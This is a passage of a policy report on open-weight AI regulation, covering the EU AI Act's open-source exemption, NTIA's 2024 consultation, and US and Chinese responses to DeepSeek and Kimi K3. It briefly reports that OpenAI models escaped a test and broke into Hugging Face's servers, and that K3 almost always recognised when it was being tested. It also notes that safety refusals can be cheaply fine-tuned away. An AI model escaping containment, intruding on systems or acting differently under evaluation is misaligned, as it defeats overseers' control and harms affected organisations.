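The result suited the organizations behind the joint paper, though one of them, Open Future, thought it went too far. Open Future had wanted two tiers of duties for all models, open and closed. It called the additional exemption "Frankenstein-like" because an open model could now have less documentation than a closed one, although good documentation is one of the main benefits of an open project. Companies that wanted to avoid even basic transparency might adopt an open licence while ignoring its spirit.

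This is a fair criticism, but the harm is probably limited. To use the exemption, a company has to give away its weights for any purpose, which is a lot to give up to avoid preparing two sets of documents. It must still summarize its training content. Creative Commons' *EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023) welcomed the flexibility of this requirement, since developers would not have to list every work they had used.

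ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics* had warned of a different loophole, in which companies could falsely claim to be open source if the term was left undefined. The conditions in Article 53(2) partly address this, but they do not specify which licences qualify.

### What the 2025 guidelines added

The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's website. In July 2025 the Commission, which enforces the duties, published non-binding guidelines on how it would interpret them.

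Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This excludes many small community models. The Lisbon model used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is large enough to count.

A licence does not qualify if it restricts the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or imposes extra conditions on companies with many users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission, so on this reading Llama models do not get the exemption. The guidelines do allow narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, so a developer can forbid people from using its model to make weapons and still qualify.

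They also set a test for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* summarizes it as using more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is 1.6 × 10^23 operations for the Lisbon model and 1.2 × 10^25 for the company's larger one. Because the threshold is relative, the more powerful the original model, the more someone can change it without taking on any duties.

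Someone who spent a few thousand dollars training away the larger model's refusals would use a tiny fraction of that compute and so would have no duties, as under the final text of SB 1047.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter lists staged release as a possible precaution and calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning.

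This standard is hard for open-weight models to meet, given how quickly such fine-tuning defeated the safeguards that Casper described in 2025. A developer whose model would be dangerous without its safeguards may therefore be unable to publish the weights while complying with the Code, even though neither the Code nor the Act bans open weights. This problem does not arise if the model lacks the dangerous ability even without safeguards.

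The Code also requires its signatories to protect a model's weights from theft, but only until they publish the weights. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

Drafts of the Code also raised concerns about acceptable-use policies. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an Open Source Initiative staff member who had worked on the Act's exemption in an earlier job wrote that the third draft had made these policies optional. He thought they made sense for a hosted service, but that nobody could enforce them on a model running on a user's own machine.

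Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded, but the Commission could still fine the developer for inadequate testing.

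## The NTIA consultation of 2024

While the EU was settling the details of its AI Act, President Biden used his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 to ask the Commerce Department whether open weights needed any rules. Nine months later NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, concluded that the evidence did not justify either imposing restrictions or ruling them out for the future.

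### What the government asked

In section 4.6 of the order, Biden told the commerce secretary to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The secretary then had to send him a report on the models' benefits and risks, with recommendations for policy and regulation. NTIA handled both tasks, in consultation with the secretary of state.

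NTIA's request for comment, published in the Federal Register (2024), contained nine main questions, most of them in several parts. NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, other software and existing sources of information, and what open weights did for competition, research, safety and civil rights. It asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already online, and at what cost; whether websites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards; and whether some people should have access to open-weight models and others not. It also asked whether 10^26 operations, the figure in both the executive order and SB 1047, would remain a useful threshold.

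The questions allowed for every position, but the introduction was more favorable to openness. NTIA began with the benefits to small businesses, scientists and outside overseers, and suggested that open models could help people resist authoritarian governments. It then described the risks, including fake intimate images and disinformation.

### Who replied

NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments, and it repeated that figure in its July report. *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, from the Open Source Initiative, gives the count as 362. Neither organization explains the difference. Late submissions may account for some of it, since NTIA's report cites a response that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent in May, well after the deadline.

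The comments are a poor guide to how widely each view was held. The Open Source Initiative summarized 31 of them, and almost all favoured openness or warned against broad restrictions. But the Initiative campaigns for open source, and its selection omits the Center for AI Policy and MIRI, two of the commenters most worried about catastrophe. Many of the other commenters were companies or trade associations with products to protect.

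### Comments in favour of holding some weights back

The Center for AI Policy's two main recommendations were that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second depends on the first, because a government can stop a release only if it anticipates the danger.

Other commenters explained why they trusted closed models more. NTIA quotes Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, who called open-weight models "unsecured" and stressed how easily users can remove their safeguards. The report supports his point with a study in which researchers fine-tuned away the safety features of one Llama 2 model for less than $200. The Transformative Futures Institute recommended structured access, for example through APIs, which would let many people use a model while the developer filtered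 dangerous content and kept testing for problems.

OpenAI cited a case in which it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In the passage NTIA quotes, OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The argument is good for GPT-4, which was then among the leading models, but weaker for GPT-3.5. Stability AI told NTIA that Meta's open Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 within about eight months, so hackers who lost their accounts could probably have switched to an open model of similar quality. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

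Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more concerned about rival governments. US export controls limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies could buy for training. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) pointed out that these companies could get around the controls by downloading American models they could not train themselves. He also worried that a state's hackers might have private collections of working exploits, and records of how they developed them, and could fine-tune a downloaded model on this material. Public tests of the original model would then underestimate what that state could do with it.

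Yet Withers did not want to end open releases. He argued that a country that relies on American models may neglect its own research, so letting other countries depend on them could have some advantage. He thought that while the American lead lasted, the government might encourage the release of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the release of the most advanced ones. NTIA attributes this comment to CNAS in one endnote and to Withers in another, but CNAS presents it as a response by one of its experts, so it is safer to treat it as his own view.

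The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability isn't final, because other people can add it later. Its example was Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, which Arc Institute researchers released in February 2024. Less than a month later, according to the comment NTIA quotes, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The example shows how fast people can extend a model, but not that anyone came closer to a weapon, since gene therapy commonly uses these viruses.

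### Comments against restrictions

According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI thought restrictions on open weights would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. It argued that the people closest to a model's use should be able to set its limits, monitor its internal behaviour and check its training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. A hospital, for instance, knows much better than a model's developer which mistakes would harm its patients. This argument supports open weights for ordinary uses but does not address the Center for AI Policy's concern about people who want to cause harm.

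The letter that Mozilla and CDT organized reached the commerce secretary on 25 March, two days before the deadline. Its signatories argued that open models make it cheaper for small businesses and people from more diverse communities to build with AI, and speed up science because other researchers can repeat the work. They asked the government to consider the marginal risk of open models instead of their total risk.

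CDT (2024) developed the argument in its own comment, largely by comparison with open-source software. About 96% of codebases contain open-source software, and one study CDT cites found that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. CDT did not claim that openness always disperses power. It acknowledged that Google had strengthened its own position through its open mobile operating system and browser, but thought Apple and Microsoft would have been even more dominant without them. It also conceded that open AI might not have the same effects as open-source software.

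CDT gathered some more direct evidence by interviewing companies that build on AI models. The interviewees complained that developers of closed models often changed their models, APIs or terms, which made it hard to keep a product stable. They also found that a model's built-in safeguards could interfere when they stress-tested their own applications. CDT also feared that if many employers or lenders relied on the same closed model, they might all reject the same people. It warned against regulating open models broadly "based on speculative risks", and thought that the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit what the government could do.

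Some companies went further than the civil-society groups. Databricks, a software company, argued for allowing open weights "even at the frontier level" and placing most duties on whoever deploys a model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of warnings from AI companies that want protection from competition. Its own investments gave it a commercial reason to dispute those warnings.

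### Comments that asked for thresholds or better evidence

The Future Society wanted the government to define categories such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk", and to tie safety measures to test results. According to the Open Source Initiative, the group also feared that overly restrictive policies would concentrate the market. The group considered this a safety problem as well as an economic one, because companies with few competitors may have less reason to be transparent and accountable, which would make it harder for governments to gather evidence about the risks. The two positions are compatible if the thresholds are high enough to affect only a few models.

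Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, thought every foundation model, open or closed, needs some precautions in proportion to its risk. It accepted voluntary frameworks as part of the solution. In the passage NTIA quotes, RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, said that anyone who wants to control open models should consider which foreign developers could build equally capable ones, and should coordinate with other countries.

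| Commenter | What it wanted done about weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available | Danger from highly capable AI |
| Transformative Futures Institute | Offer structured access | Developers can filter content and block misuse |
| Caleb Withers (CNAS) | Discourage release of the most advanced US models, encourage release near China's level | Keeping the American lead |
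| The Future Society | Set risk categories and thresholds, with measures that depend on test results | Risk from some models, but also from a concentrated market |
| Partnership on AI | Take precautions in proportion to risk, for open and closed models | Appropriate precautions differ between models |
| RAND | Before controlling weights, check who abroad could match them | Controls in one country may not work |
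| CDT and Mozilla | Avoid broad regulation, and judge open models by their marginal risk | Competition, research and civil rights |
| EleutherAI | Do not restrict | High cost, little benefit |
| Databricks | Allow release even at the frontier | Benefits greatly exceed the marginal risks |

The Future of Life Institute is hard to place in this comparison. In the part of its comment that NTIA quotes, the institute says only that supposedly open systems lie along a spectrum of access, with different benefits and risks at each point. Google, Intel and the Open Technology Institute said almost the same thing, so the quotation is little evidence of what the Future of Life Institute wanted.

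Commenters also disagreed about how soon open models match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI thought the answer depended mostly on funding, which a handful of wealthy people could withdraw at any time. Withers expected the gap to widen as training costs passed $1 billion and leading developers became more secretive. CSET suggested asking the developers directly, though it doubted they would want to answer. NTIA later called this gap the "policymaking runway" and made it one of the main things for the government to measure.

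### How NTIA measured risk

NTIA published its report at the end of July, after reading the comments and holding two public events. It judged open-weight models by their marginal risks and marginal benefits. NTIA thought the comparison with open models people can already download mattered mainly when a government was considering restricting weights.

NTIA added that an unsafe open model does not become acceptable just because equally unsafe systems exist. This partly addresses the worry that a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. But NTIA did not explain how officials should apply this warning alongside the comparison to existing open models, under which a model no more dangerous than its predecessors adds no marginal risk.

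According to NTIA, commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right approach. The 17 comments it cites as examples came mostly from companies, trade associations and supporters of openness. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is also among those cited, but the Center for AI Policy and MIRI are not. The idea had some support on the restrictive side, since Anderljung and colleagues had also judged models by marginal risk a year earlier. The sides disagreed more about how to act when nobody could measure marginal risk, a problem that Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had made prominent.

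### What the evidence showed in 2024

NTIA examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first. It stated that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with these weapons than they could get from the internet, though an endnote mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible exception. Designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, since someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. But NTIA thought future models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning. The finding about existing models quickly became outdated, as Anthropic treated its Opus 4 model as a potentially serious risk in the same field in 2025.

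The evidence on cyberattacks was also mixed. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other ways of deceiving people, and noted that hackers already had plenty of free tools. Defenders also benefited, because they could adapt an open model to their own systems. CISA had distinguished deliberate harms from those that the people deploying a model don't want, such as a security flaw in a power company's software. Public scrutiny helps with unwanted harms but does much less about deliberate ones, which were the main concern of those who wanted to restrict weights.

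The clearest evidence of harm concerned models that were mostly outside the report's scope. Thorn, a child-protection organization, told NTIA that people were already using open models to produce sexual images of children. NTIA accepted that open models made it easier to create such images, as well as intimate images of adults without their consent. But people made these images with models far below 10 billion parameters, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion had about 3 billion. Evo, the biology model, had 7 billion. A restriction that used the executive order's size threshold would not have covered any of these models.

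Loss of control received much less attention. The executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered systems that could evade human control through deception. In an endnote, NTIA called this risk speculative and said that AI agents were not yet capable enough for a deeper discussion. It did note that people who hold the weights can give a model more freedom to act than its developer intended. NTIA's description of agents was reasonable for 2024, but its assessment left out MIRI's main concern.

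NTIA only partly accepted the argument from supporters of openness that open weights would increase competition. It doubted that they would much affect the market for the most advanced models, because few companies can afford the computing power to train them, but it expected more competition among products built on those models. Open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled the chips and the skilled staff. They might also reduce dependence on a single closed model, but NTIA pointed out that a very popular open model could create the same dependence.

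### Three options

NTIA considered three broad policies. The government could restrict the weights of some models, monitor the risks while preparing to act, or leave developers alone and perhaps promote openness with subsidies and procurement rules.

Restrictions might keep dangerous biological models away from people who would misuse them and make it harder for rival countries to copy American work. But they would slow safety research and could drive investment and talent abroad. The risk would remain if other countries let their developers publish similar models. NTIA also noted the argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software, but did not say whether it was right.

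A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but it would leave the government less able to understand the risks or respond to them. NTIA chose monitoring, while acknowledging that many agencies would need new staff and that small companies might struggle with demands for information. It also acknowledged that if the government monitored badly, it could spend a lot of money without reducing the risk.

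NTIA decided against restricting weights immediately, mainly because it thought a ban would cut off some of the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified. But it also recognized that because researchers mostly study models that are already public, proof that a model is too dangerous to release might appear only after its release.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA tried to avoid this problem by using closed models as an early warning. If open models usually match closed ones within months or years, tests of today's best closed models show what open models may soon be able to do. NTIA therefore wanted independent or government audits of certain closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was already planning to test leading models before and after deployment. NTIA also recommended criteria for deciding which models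 should be tested before their developers published the weights, and wanted the results made public as far as possible. It was therefore closer to the supporters of testing than its decision not to restrict weights might suggest.

Officials would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance. NTIA warned against relying on model size alone. Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the executive order's definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Llama 2 70B was much larger and did meet the definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including computing power, training data, the kinds of information a model can process, and how many people use it.

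If the risks crossed a threshold, the government could limit a class of models to vetted users, allow the public to use them only through a hosted service, or forbid public access altogether. It might use existing export-control law or ask Congress for new powers. NTIA thought that such restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk", and that other measures would often work better, such as controls on physical materials or improved filters for phishing emails. It also wanted the government to keep supporting openness, for instance with subsidies and public computing power for researchers.

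NTIA did not settle the most disputed question, which was how far the risks must outweigh the benefits to justify restrictions. It said "sufficiently" in one place and "substantially" in another, and defined neither word. The Center for AI Policy and EleutherAI could therefore both have accepted the procedure and still disagreed about whether to restrict any given model.

### An example of a threshold

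An appendix to the report shows how the procedure might work for a weapon made with a model's help. NTIA offered it as an example and did not recommend its thresholds. Experts would test the best open and closed models to learn how much training a person would still need to make the weapon, and how hard the materials would be to get. The possible responses would depend on the findings. In the table below, "weights" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of a particular type, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API.

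| Source of the materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or specialized bachelor's degree | Specialized master's degree | Specialized doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
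| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

If tests show that a model would let someone with a specialized master's degree make a weapon from ingredients that a specialist supplier sells without legal limits, the government would consider restricting either that type of model or the ingredients. It would not consider restricting weights if only people with doctorates could make the weapon, presumably because so few people would be involved and many of them would need less help. Restricting weights is the only option in just two of the 16 cases, where the materials are already heavily regulated but a hobbyist or an average adult could still make the weapon.

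Under this procedure, the government could act on tests of a closed model, before any attack had happened and even before any open model had the dangerous ability. This partly answers the objection that evidence always arrives too late. However, the government would have to test the right models and finish before another developer published an equally capable one.

### Whose arguments NTIA accepted

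Supporters of openness got the result they wanted for the time being, and NTIA accepted much of their reasoning. It adopted marginal risk as its standard, treated outside research as a benefit to safety, and repeated CDT's concern about many institutions relying on one model. Supporters of restriction did better than the headline suggested. NTIA accepted, in part by citing Seger and colleagues, that nobody can reverse a release and that closed models' safeguards are easier to maintain. It also kept the option that the Center for AI Policy had asked the government to use, but rejected the claim that the existing evidence justified using it.

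Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), welcomed the outcome in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024). He argued that NTIA was not merely waiting to see what happened, because it had called for investment in the staff and infrastructure to assess AI's harms. He preferred to regulate harmful uses through civil-rights law, audits and privacy legislation, and to prohibit uses such as discriminatory hiring technology when nothing else could prevent the harm. These measures work better against an employer or landlord whom a court can find and punish than against the anonymous attackers in NTIA's example.

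Venzke's defence also depended on the government investing in its capacity to deal with the risks. NTIA had admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of them or respond to them effectively. Without that capacity, NTIA's advice would in practice amount to the hands-off policy it had rejected.

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. NTIA's recommendations were only advice and did not need to be repealed, but they lost much of their support inside the government. NTIA had based its analysis on the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and had urged agencies to continue the hiring drive that the order began.

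In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new center kept part of the early-warning system in place by continuing to test models for risks to national security.

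## Responses to DeepSeek and later Chinese open models

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. SB 1047 and the NTIA consultation had mostly been about what American developers should be free to publish. The US government could limit the chips DeepSeek bought and restrict Americans' use of its models, but it could not make the company test a model before releasing it or keep the weights private.

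DeepSeek's low reported training cost was as much of a shock as its R1 model. A month before R1 came out, the company had reported training a model of roughly GPT-4's level for $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). After the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day, according to Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025). Bank of America called DeepSeek's figure misleading because it left out the cost of research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Whatever the true cost, the policy problem was that anyone could now download a strong model from a country whose government had not taken part in the debate over open weights.

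### Chips as the point of control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on DeepSeek on 29 January. He argued that US controls on chip exports were slowing Chinese companies and should become stricter. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal lower cost. He thought reasoning models were at a temporary "crossover point" where several companies could build good ones. He expected this to end once developers spent far more computing power on them.

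Under this argument, governments would control chips instead of weights. A government that cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model may still be able to limit how powerful a model that company can train. Chip controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the same day, reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Both could be partly right. Scarcity may well produce better methods, but a company with plenty of chips can use them too, and DeepSeek had published many of its own.

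### Non-proliferation, agreement and American alternatives

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a strategy that borrowed from nuclear policy, in which states would deter one another from seizing dominance through AI, compete in ordinary ways, and cooperate on non-proliferation to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. For AI, non-proliferation means controlling weights as well as chips, since someone who has a model's weights does not need to train it.

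Model weights are easy to copy, unlike the scarce, hard-to-move materials that nuclear non-proliferation relies on. A single developer can also undo everyone else's restraint by publishing an equally dangerous model. The strategy therefore needs China to cooperate, or at least to act in its own interest, since terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten China too. R1 made the need for an agreement more obvious, but it did not make one easier to reach. PauseAI's proposed international agency would address the risk of a single developer publishing a dangerous model more directly, by requiring approval for powerful models wherever developers trained them.

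Others wanted the United States to release more open models. They reasoned that if companies around the world were going to build on open models, it was better that those models were American. Caleb Withers had proposed a limited version of this to NTIA in 2024. The Trump administration adopted the broader aim of promoting open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

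The same dispute returned in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot offered the model through its own service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, American technology shares fell and policymakers in Washington argued about what to do.

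In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the White House had also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans. In June 2026 TechRadar reported that the White House had also held back from listing DeepSeek before Trump's visit to China, although an interagency committee had recommended the listing.

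On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Fable charge concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended that practice and open models generally, but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

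Moonshot attributed K3's performance to changes in its architecture. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

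### What K3 could do

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In the first, the institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

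The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. But the network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small and poorly protected organizations.

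In the institutes' tests, K3 was clearly ahead of earlier open models but well behind the best closed ones. The institutes called these results preliminary, and they tested nothing in biology. In a separate audit of K3's behaviour, Anzen Research found that the model almost always recognized when it was being tested, which is a reason for caution about any reassuring result. The two governments had evidence about a Chinese model before its release, as NTIA had recommended for American models, but neither had the power to delay the release.

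### The open letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organizations published a letter against restricting open weights. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and that these leading closed developers stood to gain most from a crackdown (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

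| Date in 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 24 July (25) | Companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Perplexity, Arena, Replit, Palantir, Dell, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Box, Telnyx and Mariana Minerals. Investors: Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Emergence Capital. Other organizations: Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the American Innovators Network |
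| 25–26 July | OpenAI and Google join |
| By 3 August (more than 270) | The list also includes Amazon, AMD, Cisco, Databricks, EleutherAI, GitHub, Intel and SpaceX |

The original text, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes a mostly economic case for open weights: they let organizations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among suppliers, and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. The signatories asked the government to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune* that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot, and that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips.

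The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This phrase matters most for the dispute among safety organizations because it leaves open whether worrying results in laboratory tests would count as demonstrated harm. The signatories supported testing and outside scrutiny but did not ask for mandatory tests before publication.

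An incident that month gave some support to their point about defenders. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on a commercial closed model blocked its work, so it used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Indian Express. A closed developer could have solved this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face needed help immediately and already had access to a suitable open model. GLM-5.2 was well below the frontier, so the case does not show that defenders need the weights of the most capable models.

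### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, had written that leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on behalf of himself and the company. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

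His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the model has open weights, and the worst case might be a model that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could add to these risks, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce them, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

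Amodei asked for three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

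He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology he expected them to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing a defence takes years.

The testing proposal is close to NTIA's and to that of Tse and colleagues, and many signatories of the letter could probably accept it. But Amodei did not say how capable a model must be before testing applies, or what should happen if it fails. The tests would be too easy for open models if regulators let developers count safeguards that users can remove, but if they don't, a closed model could pass while an open model with the same abilities failed. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable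 modules as one possible way to make open weights safer.

### Where the safety organizations stood

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, divided the safety-aligned organizations along familiar lines. Mozilla was one of the first 25 signatories, and the list of more than 270 names also includes EleutherAI and Goodfire, an interpretability research company. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI are not on the list. Their absence means little, because most signatories are companies and investors and the letter is largely about American competitiveness.

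EleutherAI's signature is consistent with its earlier position, when it had wanted to publish models the size of GPT-3 but withhold one with a quadrillion parameters. K3 is about 16 times the size of GPT-3, but a quadrillion-parameter model would be more than 350 times the size of K3.

### What the governments did next

The US government did not ban Chinese open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to American chips. In *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, Schwartz described discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary. Commerce added no companies to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Commerce then added seven companies linked to the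 cloud business of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that US authorities had been investigating for possibly diverting chips to China.

Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. BIS (2026) closed this gap with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. Overseas data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

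People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that the pressure was working. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would work faster than the chip rule because they hinder the updates between major releases (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). He expected the chip rule to hinder mainly the large training runs behind new flagships.

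These are early forecasts, partly from anonymous sources, and the companies were already adapting. One source said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead and was looking for computing power in Europe. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it claims can match models three or four times that size. If the claim is true, it supports Brookings's January 2025 argument that scarcity leads to efficiency.

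Meanwhile, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that would require a licence to export the weights of certain large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the criteria: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but K3 and three others had passed the parameter threshold. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the controls would not cover access through an API or a website.

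The draft left it unclear whether posting weights online counts as an export. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on large models mainly protect intellectual property, so they are not evidence that Beijing shares American fears about misuse. The controls might lead companies to release some models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would be exempt.

### Is restraint pointless if others publish?

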